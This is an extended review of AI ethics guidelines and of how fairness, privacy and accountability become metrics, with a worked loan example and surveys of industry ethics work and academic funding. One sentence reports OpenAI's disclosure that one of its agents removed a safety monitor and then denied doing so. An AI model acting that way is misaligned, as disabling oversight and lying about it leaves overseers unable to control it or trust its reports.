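Anthropic's constitution treats power at greater length, mainly as something Claude might help someone seize. It argues that illegitimate takeovers have usually needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could make their cooperation unnecessary unless AI systems also refuse to help. This argument about how societies check power is structural, but the remedy is again a property of the model. A refusal to assist a coup would do nothing about power that Anthropic gained lawfully by selling a successful product.

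Guidelines also give some attention to business models. LLMBase's *OpenAI Model Spec evolves into comprehensive framework for AI behavior* describes a rule called "No other objectives", which commits OpenAI to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The rule answers part of the complaint about selling attention, but it governs only the content of responses and not the choice of what to sell. OpenAI also relies on the market. In 2025 it justified giving developers wide latitude on the grounds that those who restricted users too much would be "less competitive in an open market". That reassurance works only while users have alternatives. Anthropic is more candid about the commercial setting, and admits in its constitution that a wiser civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

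Company and intergovernmental documents differ most on labour and the environment. OpenAI's five values and its red lines, the commitments that the company says it will uphold in every deployment, do not mention unemployment or energy use, although the red lines forbid forced labour. Google's principles also omit both topics and instead promise "pioneering technical solutions to address risks". UNESCO recommends that governments and businesses assess AI's energy consumption, carbon footprint and use of raw materials. It also wants governments to work with unions on a fair transition for at-risk workers, and to explore safety nets for those whom retraining cannot help. The OECD similarly asks governments to support displaced workers.

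Guidelines differ on whether a system should be built or used at all, and they don't always improve over time. UNESCO states that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, or where its environmental harm would be disproportionate. The OECD wants people to be able to override or decommission a system that risks undue harm, but this concerns systems that already exist. OpenAI's red lines rule out certain uses, but the first aim in the 2025 Spec was to "iteratively deploy models", so deployment was a starting point. Anthropic discusses abstaining from AI development and explains why it has bet on taking part. Google moved away from such limits in 2025, when it replaced the list of applications it had promised in 2018 not to pursue with a general weighing of benefits and risks.

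### Are guidelines worth repairing?

Google's revision is consistent with Munn's argument in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022) that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated and toothless. He calls them meaningless because writers can agree on a word but disagree about what it implies. The Montréal Declaration, for example, promotes the well-being of "all sentient creatures", yet computing benefits some creatures while its carbon emissions harm others. He calls the principles isolated because companies have their own cultures and the engineers who apply the principles have studied little ethics. One survey of 12 Australian university curricula found that they covered professionalism but neglected the good of society and the planet.

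The objection that AI ethics principles are toothless has the most direct evidence. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its AI projects against its principles, but gave it no power to stop a project. Munn also cites interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues at five companies involved in AI development, a small sample. Every participant agreed that ethics was important but said that the company's development practices did not take it into account.

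Munn's most ambitious claim is that principles are dangerous as well as useless, because they absorb money and expertise that would do more good elsewhere. This assumes a fixed budget, and he does not show that a company that wrote fewer principles would spend the savings on justice rather than on its products.

Munn wants people to think both more broadly and more narrowly. The broad approach, which he calls AI justice, looks at systems of oppression and involves the groups that AI harms most. The narrow one improves accuracy and documentation, for instance through facial datasets balanced by gender and skin type, or "datasheets" that record a dataset's collection method and limits. Much of this narrow work consists of technical fixes, so the critique applies to Munn's programme unless organisations also do the broad work, which he admits is harder and less developed.

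Defenders of guidelines reply that these faults arise because guidelines are new, and that better ones already avoid many of them. People who disagree about the definition of privacy still agree about many violations of it, so a guideline can build on existing data protection law or adopt the strictest reading. Where values conflict, it can require developers to choose, explain the choice and publish it. Some guidelines contain dozens of such requirements, assigned to particular stages of development. Defenders see enforcement as a separate job for regulators and standards bodies, which can later enforce the text of a guideline. They add that guidelines already include much of what Munn recommends, including audits, transparency and consultation with minorities. A later version of the Montréal Declaration states that AI development must help to eliminate relationships of domination based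 on power, wealth or knowledge.

The reply is strongest on vagueness, because an outsider can check whether a choice has been published, whatever the right definition of fairness may be. It is weaker on corporate culture, because a company could claim that a training day met the proposed requirement to establish a culture that promotes ethical behaviour. The defenders' comparison with the CE mark, which manufacturers often put on their own products to certify that they meet European standards, is also weaker than it seems, because European law backs the mark. The newer wording of the Montréal Declaration explicitly mentions domination, but still requires that the development of AI help to end it.

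The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution support the defenders on one important point. Both documents are specific, and because the companies train their models to follow them, they shape how widely used models behave, an effect Munn did not anticipate. They are hardly useless, although the effect is imperfect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and its disclosure a week earlier that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

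On structural questions, the documents support Munn's critique. UNESCO's Recommendation shows that a guideline can cover labour, market power, environmental harm and the decision not to use AI, but it is addressed mainly to governments, which are free to ignore it. The companies have found a way to enforce their principles, but it works only on models. No comparable mechanism holds a company to its promises about its own conduct, and Google was able to withdraw its list of forbidden applications by editing a web page.

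## How a principle becomes a metric

Researchers use the term operationalization for replacing a broad concept, such as fairness, with a quantity that engineers can calculate. Each step can discard part of the concept. Something similar happens to privacy and accountability, but fairness is the best-studied case, and researchers often use lending as an example.

### From a word to a software tool

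In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) describe how researchers usually choose an ideal of fairness, turn it into a metric, and then adjust an algorithm until it meets the metric. Programmers can package the result as a tool for other organisations.

A fairness ideal leaves things out even before it becomes a metric. Some researchers want a model to treat similar people similarly. Others want it to affect groups equally, or accept a difference between groups if the purpose of the decision justifies it. Nearly all these ideals compare people with one another. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the facts of the case. Comparing groups would reveal no problem, even though every defendant has been denied a fair hearing. Definitions of fairness often leave out the decision process as well. Of the 45 software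 engineering reviews that Valença and de Souza Santos studied, only 19 defined fairness partly by how people or systems reach decisions.

People can agree on an ideal and still disagree about how to measure it. "Race should make no difference to lending" could mean that approvals are statistically independent of race, or that race has no causal effect on them. Testing for statistical independence requires only data about applicants and decisions, while testing for a causal effect also requires a model of how race affects people's lives. The two tests can give different results for the same bank. A measure also requires a list of groups to compare. Researchers usually take theirs from anti-discrimination law, so the list doesn't cover an employee whose manager marks her down for her height or weight.

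Many metrics also need a record of the right answer, but the available record is often only a proxy for it. In *Rethinking Fairness*, a survey of 58 critiques, Weinberg (2022) reports the objection that models said to predict crime rely on recorded arrests, convictions or imprisonment. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will look more criminal in the data. Lending records have a different gap, because banks never find out whether the people they rejected would have repaid.

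Social scientists use the term construct validity for how well a measure captures the concept behind it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply the idea to algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness*. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) adds that people who encounter a "fair" system may expect equal treatment, equitable treatment, justice or dignity, and one number is unlikely to capture them all. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) argues that researchers have rushed to decide how to measure unfairness before specifying what it means in the setting they are studying.

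The metric next becomes a constraint. The bank still maximises its profit, but only among lending rules that keep the gap between groups small:

maximise profit(rule), subject to gap(rule) ≤ limit

To meet the limit, engineers can change the training data, the learning process or the score an applicant needs. The problem no longer includes other things the bank could change, such as the interest rate or loan size, or the causes of the gap. Ignoring those causes can backfire. Fazelpour and Lipton recount a 2018 study by Lipton and colleagues, which used admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science. An algorithm that had to admit men and women at equal rates, without using gender directly, did so by favouring subfields that more women had historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction. This put women applying in male-dominated subfields, such as machine learning, at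 a disadvantage, although those subfields had the greatest shortage of women.

In a software tool, the metric is a function that takes decisions and group labels and returns a number. The same function works for loans, parole and school places, so it contains nothing specific to any of them. Companies offer toolkits of such functions. The philosopher Ricky Mouser suggests in *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that some metrics spread for essentially random social reasons. Researchers look up the most popular papers and try to beat their scores, so a few metrics become standard and frame the discussion before ethicists or regulators join it. Mouser offers this as an observation and gives no data on how researchers choose metrics.

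### Three metrics and 2,000 loan applicants

Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for loans. Because group A is wealthier, 600 of its applicants would repay, compared with 300 in group B. In both groups, the bank's model approves 80% of the applicants who would repay (its true-positive rate) and 10% of those who would not (its false-positive rate). The bank therefore lends to 520 people in A, of whom 480 repay, and to 310 in B, of whom 240 repay.

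The bank passes one of three common fairness metrics and fails the other two. In the formulas below, G is the applicant's group, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, D = 1 means the bank approves the loan, and the vertical bar means "given that".

- Demographic parity requires equal approval rates: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).
- Equalized odds requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates: P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0.
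- Predictive parity requires approved applicants to be equally likely to repay: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

| | Group A | Group B | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants approved | 52% | 31% | Demographic parity: fails |
| Share of repayers approved | 80% | 80% | Equalized odds: passes |
| Share of non-repayers approved | 10% | 10% | Equalized odds: passes |
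| Share of approved applicants who repay | 92% | 77% | Predictive parity: fails |

Each metric has its merits. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalized odds and recommended it because a perfectly accurate model always passes, while a model can't pass by being accurate only for the majority. The paper also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true-positive rates. Predictive parity means that an approval is equally good evidence of repayment in both groups. Demographic parity is attractive where a society wants groups to share in something, such as jobs or university places, whatever their starting points.

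The bank could achieve demographic parity by giving each group 415 of its 830 loans. But only 300 people in B would repay, so at least 115 of B's borrowers would default, even if the bank identified every repayer. At least 185 people in A who would have repaid would get no loan.

All three formulas contain only decisions, outcomes and group membership. The results would be the same whether B's applicants were poorer by chance or because banks had refused to lend to their parents.

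### Why the metrics conflict

As long as the groups repay at different rates, no model can satisfy all three metrics. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links two of them in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the share of a group that would repay, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of approved applicants who repay, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The equation comes from counting approvals. Mistaken approvals make up FPR × (1 − p) of the group and correct ones make up TPR × p, so the ratio of mistaken to correct approvals must equal (1 − PPV)/PPV.

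The value of p/(1 − p) is 1.5 in group A and about 0.43 in group B, so if the groups have the same PPV and TPR, their false-positive rates must differ. For example, to raise B's repayment rate to 92% while still approving 80% of its repayers, the bank could approve only 20 (2.9%) of the 700 people in B who would default, compared with 10% in A. The bank could avoid the conflict between these two metrics by never lending to anyone who would default, but it would still fail demographic parity.

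Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They consider three conditions. The scores should be calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 70% repay. Repayers should have the same average score in both groups, and so should non-repayers. All three conditions can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups repay at the same rate.

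The loan figures make the proof short. Let x be the average score of repayers and y the average score of non-repayers. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal the share of the group that repays, so:

0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6 in group A

0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3 in group B

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so every repayer scores 100% and every non-repayer scores zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if one of the two exceptions nearly holds. The result also applies to a human loan officer who estimates probabilities, so replacing the algorithm with a person would not avoid it.

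The dispute over COMPAS, the software that predicts reoffending, was a conflict of this kind. Journalists objected to its unequal error rates, and its maker replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both were right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with predictive parity was bound to have unequal error rates.

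Fazelpour and Lipton interpret the theorems as showing that a single decision-maker in an unequal world can't remove every inequality at once. They disagree with readers who have concluded that fairness is impossible, because the bank controls only its own decisions, not its applicants' wealth. The loan example supports them. If 450 people in each group could repay, the same model would approve 415 people in each group, 360 of whom would repay, and it would satisfy all three metrics. It would make 830 loans in total, with 110 defaults, the same as before. The metrics therefore conflict because of unequal wealth, which they don't measure.

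### What happens to the borrowers

Lending also changes borrowers' credit scores, an effect that *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models over one round of loans. In its simulation, repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so borrowers gain on average only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank needs at least an 80% chance of repayment to break even.

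With these figures, sharing the 830 loans equally would harm the group it is supposed to help. Under the original rule, group B gains 7,500 points (240 × 75 − 70 × 150). To reach 415 loans, the bank must lend to 105 more people in B, but only 60 of B's rejected applicants would have repaid. Even if the bank finds all 60, the additional loans reduce B's gain by 2,250 points. If it chooses the 105 at random from B's rejected applicants, about nine will repay, and B's average score will end up lower than if nobody had borrowed.

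Liu and colleagues found a similar effect using a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score, while equal opportunity had about the same effect on it as maximising profit. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the rules lowered that average. More generally, they found that both fairness criteria can improve a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the circumstances.

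The model does not show that fairness metrics usually backfire. It assumes that a rejection has no effect on the applicant, although someone refused a loan might have to miss a training course. It covers a single round of lending, and the 75 and 150 points are assumptions. Liu and colleagues also found that the case for fairness criteria is stronger if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because it would then lend that group too little.

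A later paper, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), compares lending policies on the populations that result from them, instead of on the original data, and shows that putting more weight on fairness can be better for both lender and applicants. For policies that help the worse-off group without lowering anyone's approval rate, a sufficiently high weight on fairness is beneficial if lending to disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point makes them less costly customers in future than rejecting them would.

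Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that if the lender's loss depends only on the accuracy of its predictions, its results can improve because applicants have become less able to repay. Someone who is almost certain to default is easy to classify.

Other researchers are more pessimistic about the usual metrics. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue in *Designing equitable algorithms* that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off. Narayanan (2025) calls the link between an algorithm's statistical properties and people's lives "nebulous" at best in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, and wants researchers to examine algorithms within the organisations that use them. Still, Liu and colleagues discovered the harm through measurement, using credit scores instead of approval rates.

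### Privacy and accountability

Privacy has a more elegant metric than fairness does. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a property of methods for publishing statistics. A method M has this property if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set of possible results R:

P(M(X) in R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(X′) in R)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, so the published statistics reveal very little about whether that person took part. For a simple count, the usual method is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is 10 here.

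Suppose the bank uses this method to publish how many of B's 1,000 applicants would repay. The published figure will typically be within 10 or so of the true 300. The method protects each applicant, but every other lender can now see that only about 30% of group B repays. A lender could use that figure to refuse someone from B whose record was never in the data. The definition deliberately allows this, since statistics that revealed nothing about groups would be useless. That person would still be harmed by an inference about people like her, and no ε that keeps the statistic useful would prevent that harm.

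In a 2022 article on the blind spots of AI ethics, Hagendorff criticised such methods for treating privacy as an individual's control over personal data, when newer research treats it as something people can protect only together. He also warned that differential privacy could increase the collection of sensitive data, because it gives organisations access to sources that privacy concerns had closed to them. Finally, he argued that facts about someone's health or sexual orientation are sensitive because other people discriminate, so the real problem is intolerance. Intolerance may be the root cause, but a person who would lose her job next month if her employer learned of her illness needs protection before society becomes tolerant.

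Accountability has no comparable formula, and organisations tend to turn it into records. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it in 2007 as a relationship in which someone has to explain their conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Engineers can log the data and model version behind each decision and document the model's purpose and known errors. Auditors can then check these records.

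These records mostly help with the explanation and do little for the judgement or the consequences. A rejected applicant might learn from a log that her score was two points below the bank's cutoff, but still have no way to challenge the cutoff and nobody to appeal to. An audit comes closer to what Bovens describes if the auditor can choose the questions and somebody has to act on the answers.

### Abstraction and ideals

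*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) traces such losses to abstraction, the routine practice in computer science of ignoring most of a system in order to work on one part of it. Abstraction makes large software projects possible, but fairness depends on the people and institutions around the software, which programmers often ignore. The paper names five traps that this can lead to.

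| Trap | Mistake | Example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling too little of the system that is supposed to be fair | Testing the model but not the loan officers who can overrule it |
| Portability | Reusing a solution in a setting where it doesn't fit | Applying the bank's metric to bail, where a wrong refusal keeps someone in jail |
| Formalism | Expecting mathematics to settle a contested concept | Adopting equalized odds and treating the argument as over |
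| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a system changes the behaviour around it | Not noticing that applicants take out credit cards to raise their scores |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best remedy involves technology | Improving the model when B's applicants need grants and not debt |

An engineer could reply that all analysis abstracts, including sociology, and that a model of everything would be useless. That is a good reply to the first trap and the ripple effect, where the remedy is a larger or better model. Liu and colleagues, for instance, added the borrower's later credit score. The reply is less convincing for formalism and solutionism, because the bank can't use a larger model to settle which idea of fairness to adopt, or whether B's applicants should be borrowing at all.

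Hagendorff's 2022 article builds on his earlier claim that AI ethics favours issues with technical fixes. He argued that making explainability, fairness and privacy calculable means stripping down complex social concepts, usually leaving only the conventional version. Ethicists then adopt the issues that the technical community has already chosen and "enrich" them with philosophy. His main example is explainability. Philosophers have written a great deal about it, although only engineers can make a model explainable. Explaining how the bank's model works would also not justify the bank in using it.

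This argument is persuasive about how concepts become narrower, but less so about what AI ethics neglects. His examples of neglect include AI's environmental impact, and guidelines rarely mention energy use even though engineers can measure it.

Fazelpour and Lipton criticise the starting point of fairness metrics, using a distinction from political philosophy between ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world and try to bring the actual world closer to it. Fairness metrics apply this approach on a small scale, treating equality between groups as the ideal and any gap as the injustice. Non-ideal theorists start with an actual complaint, look for its causes, and work out who should do what about them. They still use ideals, but as hypotheses about what might help, which they can revise if the hypotheses prove wrong.

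Fazelpour and Lipton give the example of American higher education, where Asian students are better represented than white students, and white students better than Black students. Both gaps violate demographic parity, so a university that relied on this metric would correct both in the same way, even though the first exists despite a history of discrimination against Asian Americans and the second results from discrimination against Black Americans. They say that causal metrics have a similar weakness, because tracing how race influences a prediction does not establish who is responsible for the influence or what the current decision-maker owes.

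Under a non-ideal approach, the bank would find out why B is poorer and whether the bank contributed, perhaps by refusing to lend in B's neighbourhoods for decades. If it did, it might owe B more than accurate predictions. Otherwise, the main responsibility might lie with the government, employers or other lenders.

This approach also has drawbacks. Historical causes are hard to establish, and the bank has to decide on loans this week. A bank that investigates its own responsibility also has an obvious interest in finding that it has none, whereas anyone with the data can check an error rate. Fazelpour and Lipton partly allow for this by keeping the metrics as diagnostic tools that can alert people to a gap worth investigating, though they object to calling a model fair because it passes them.

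### What measurement can contribute

Computer scientists who share many of these concerns have argued for better measurement and more modest claims in response. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that computing can't solve social problems by itself, but identifies four ways it can help people who want fundamental change.

Computing can serve as a diagnostic by measuring a problem precisely. Critics of lending metrics need someone to count the 600 and the 300 before they can object to the difference. Computing can also act as a formalizer. A bank that has to write its lending rule as code must state what it is trying to maximise, which other people can then dispute. As a rebuttal, computing shows what technology can't do. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, can be used to rebut any vendor who promises a model that is fair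 in every sense. The fourth role is synecdoche, in which a part stands for the whole. A controversy about one algorithm can draw attention to a much older injustice.

Abebe and colleagues acknowledge significant risks in this work, and the COMPAS controversy illustrates one. It brought racial inequality in criminal justice to wider attention, but Weinberg concludes that it also helped to entrench statistical notions of fairness in research. People argued more about which error rate should be equal than about whether courts should use such predictions at all.

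In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) criticise the leading definitions of fairness and propose measuring other things. They argue that these definitions require equal treatment only for people of equal "merit", and so make inequalities of merit look legitimate. The definitions also cover only what happens inside the algorithm, and they compare groups with each other but leave out differences within them.

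In lending, merit means the ability to repay. Suppose the bank acquires a perfect model, which approves all 600 repayers in A, all 300 in B and nobody else. The model satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity, but it also increases the gap between the groups from 210 loans to 300.

Their first alternative is to estimate a decision rule's causal effect on inequality by comparing people's outcomes with and without the rule. Under the credit-score changes that Liu and colleagues assumed, the original lending rule raises the average score by 30 points in group A and by 7.5 in group B. This rule satisfies equalized odds, but it widens the gap between the groups by 22.5 points compared with no lending.

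This measure can mislead too. The bank could avoid widening the gap by refusing every application, which would deprive B of its 7,500 points. Reducing inequality therefore can't be the only aim, and people will disagree about how much inequality to accept in exchange for higher scores for everyone. The estimate also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which is much harder to establish than an error rate. And a bank may reasonably say that narrowing the wealth gap is the government's job.

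The second alternative is to ask about power. In their slides *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, Abebe and Kasy (2021) ask who gets to pick the algorithm's objective function, the quantity it maximises. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, borrowers gain on average if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds, but a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan requires at least 80%. Applicants between the two figures would probably benefit from loans that the bank has good reason to refuse. A lender owned by its borrowers might set the threshold lower, as far as it could afford to. Comparing error rates between groups would not reveal that the threshold was a choice.

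Changing the objective is technically feasible. Liu and colleagues describe a rule that maximises the disadvantaged group's average credit score while capping the bank's loss of profit. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) considers a decision-maker whose objective is a measure of inequality or social welfare. But these methods can't give anyone a reason to adopt them, and a bank that answers to shareholders will usually prefer its own objective.

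The fault therefore lies mainly in what people choose to measure and in who gets to choose. The evidence that fairness metrics can harm people or leave an inequality in place comes largely from measurement too. The choice can also be strategic. Weinberg recounts that in the 1970s, American civil rights and feminist activists challenged insurers for setting prices by risk group. The industry promoted "actuarial fairness" as a complex technical matter, and the debate moved from whether insurers should classify people this way to whether their predictions were accurate.

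Measurement itself is part of the problem. Defendants whose judge never looked at their cases have a complaint that does not depend on any quantity, and an institution that acts only on numbers would have no reason to consider it.

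## Why companies and researchers favour problems with technical solutions

The people who wrote the guidelines could best explain how they chose the themes, but most of the research is indirect. Researchers have interviewed the staff who handle ethics in technology companies, examined the tools those staff use, read conference papers and traced who funds academics. These studies show which ethical problems people find easy to work on, but reveal less about why a particular guideline includes privacy and omits energy use.

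### Ethics staff and their employers

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had made it a personal mission. From these interviews and fieldwork in the industry, they found three common beliefs: technology can solve social problems, the most talented people should build the solutions, and the market will reward the best solutions. Companies that hold these beliefs tend to treat ethics as an engineering problem and respond with checklists, training modules and software that tests for bias.

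The interviewees had trouble saying where ethics belonged in a company, because legal, safety and policy teams already handled similar questions. In practice, ethics came to mean whatever the company could do but was not yet doing. This could include work other than engineering. For example, one interviewee had turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for screening out problematic business customers.

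Commercial pressure also limited the options. A senior research leader said that staff would ignore an ethics process that slowed their work without adding value, because they did not have to follow it. An executive worried that a company that followed unwritten rules would lose out to rivals that did not. Presenting ethics as a technical problem also helped ethics staff win engineers' cooperation. Someone who proposes a bias test may therefore have wider concerns but expect colleagues to reject them.

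*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) drew on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff, and found three main obstacles to their work. Product teams were under pressure to launch on time. Companies judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on; one intern had three bosses in three months.

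The reliance on numbers is the best evidence in these interviews that tractability affects what people work on. The same intern had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing its users down. He never saw such proof, so the company kept pursuing engagement by default. Several ethics staff said they were trying to define fairness metrics because the company rewarded measurable goals.

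But fairness was harder to work on inside companies than critics of technical fixes might expect. When ethics staff recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked what score they needed to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. Launch deadlines also got in the way of technical work such as relabelling a dataset or testing a model on different groups. Companies were favouring speed over both technical fixes and structural change, not simply choosing the first over the second.

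Ethics staff had the knowledge to see beyond technical fixes but lacked the authority to require changes before a launch. Their backgrounds ranged from software engineering to the humanities and social sciences, and several gave an example in which the right answer was not to use AI for a feature at all. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to become a whistleblower without protection.

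Both studies are small, and people who speak to researchers may be unusually frustrated or committed. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The interviews also mainly concern what happened to the recommendations of ethics staff, who may not have written their companies' public principles.

### Toolkits

Ethics toolkits are collections of code, worksheets or guides that help people apply ethical principles at work. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) analysed 27 toolkits, 16 of them from technology companies. Most focused on technical work with machine learning models, although some described fairness as both a social and a technical problem. Many advised consulting the people a system would affect, but gave little help with finding or involving them. One called for "power-aware" community engagement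 without explaining how a team should take account of power.

Many of the toolkits also assumed that a data scientist or team that noticed an ethical problem could change the product, but ethics staff told Ali and colleagues otherwise. Only the Design Ethically toolkit included resources for workers who wanted to organise and gain more influence over product decisions.

The toolkit format may explain part of this. People who search for a toolkit want something they can use at work, and Wong and colleagues excluded material that was mainly informational or advocacy. But toolkits don't have to be for engineers. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit gives community groups questions to ask policymakers and vendors about an automated system. A company that sells such systems has little reason to produce a toolkit like that, but its engineers may also not know how. Comparing company and university toolkits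 for the same audience would help separate the effect of commercial interest from that of expertise.

### What academics publish

Academics have no products to launch, so if they also favour technical problems, commercial deadlines cannot be the whole explanation. For *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Abeba Birhane and six colleagues analysed 526 papers from the first four years (2018 to 2021) of two leading conferences, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). They read each paper's abstract, introduction and closing discussion. Two people separately coded 91% of the papers and agreed on nearly all of them.

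They classed 272 papers (52%) as concrete, meaning the paper dealt with an existing application, particular groups of people or a specific social setting. The rest treated ethics in the abstract, for example through thought experiments or mathematical definitions. The team also coded how far each paper dealt with AI's unequal effects on different groups.

| Treatment of unequal effects | Papers | Share |
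|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 213 | 40% |
| Mentioned without significant discussion | 164 | 31% |
| Discussed substantially, but not the main aim | 88 | 17% |
| Main aim of the paper | 47 | 9% |
| Handled naively or in a way that could worsen inequality | 14 | 3% |

Between 2018 and 2021, the share of concrete papers rose from 41% to 59%, and the share that discussed unequal effects substantially or as their main aim rose from 12% to 37%. If the habits of computer scientists or the interests of funders kept academics working on abstract problems, the speed of this change suggests that their influence was not very strong.

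The figures also don't measure attention to power, because the coding scheme had no category for it. A paper that adjusted a lending model to help Black applicants could get the highest marks while proposing only a technical fix, and a paper on who should own AI companies might get low ones. Two other findings are more informative. Race appeared in 102 papers and gender in 89, but socioeconomic status appeared in only eight and class in six. The team also took a closer look at papers that cited the COMPAS investigation, and many of these tried to make predictions of reoffending fairer without examining why the police and courts treat some people as more likely to offend.

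A later review found a similar narrowness in research on bias. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, examined 189 papers from the previous ten years and found that 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one. Gender featured in 80% of the papers and race or ethnicity in 30%. The 82% figure probably overstates how technical the field is, because Ghosh and Wilson screened papers for whether they produced or improved an AI system, so a sociologist's study of biased hiring would probably not have qualified.

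Ghosh and Wilson also found that only 20 of the papers (11%) recommended ways to use their results in real systems. This is some evidence against the idea that academics choose problems because companies want the solutions. Academic incentives explain it better, since a new method that beats older ones on a standard test can be published even if no one uses it.

For the newest and largest count, *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and ethics from 2020 to 2025. They defined AI safety research as work on making highly capable systems secure and preventing misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Its share grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of papers, overtaking that of AI ethics research. Of the safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics. Harms that affect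 society directly appeared in 11% of safety papers and 78% of ethics papers.

The last comparison is weak because Silva and Oduro defined AI ethics as research on the harms that AI causes to people and groups, so papers that mentioned such harms were likely to count as ethics. The 94% figure is more useful, and suggests that the newer field depends at least as much on measurement as the older one. But it doesn't show that researchers chose safety because they could measure it. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called the possibility of AI replacing humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". A researcher who agrees with Hinton has chosen the topic for its importance, whether or not he is right.

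Structural research can be published at these conferences. The Brown University Data Science Institute (2025) lists economic incentives, the distribution of power and whether to hand decisions to computers at all among FAccT's subjects. boyd (2026) reports in *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)* that Janet Vertesi presented a co-written paper on the political economy of AI at the 2026 conference. However, a conference's stated scope doesn't show how much of this research there is.

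### Who pays for the research

Companies might influence academics by paying for their work. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked for financial ties between large technology companies and computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 and whose funding they could determine, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards directly from these companies. The number rose to 32 when they included previous jobs and funding during graduate study.

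Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors who need grants will shape their projects to suit the companies that award them, even if nobody intends to manipulate anyone. They compare this to the tobacco industry, which paid for much sound research but steered money away from the health effects of smoking and towards the basic science of cancer. Funding for fairness metrics could similarly produce good research while drawing people away from asking whether a company should sell a product at all.

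However, the data show ties to industry but don't show whether those ties affected research. In the same tables, 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding had direct industry funding. This is also 58%, so companies did not fund ethics researchers unusually often. A better study would compare what professors worked on before and after a grant, or compare successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out. The broader measure can't be used to compare ethics researchers with and without ties, because only one of the 33 had none. The funding of another 16 was unknown, and the four elite universities may not be typical.

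More recent data on AI research in general suggest that company funding can influence the field even when it supports a smaller share of papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers about 49,800 papers. The share of papers at top conferences with funding from big technology companies was falling, but other researchers increasingly cited the funded papers. Widely cited work can set the standard problems even for researchers who have no company funding. The study did not examine ethics papers separately, so it does not show whether this happens in AI ethics.

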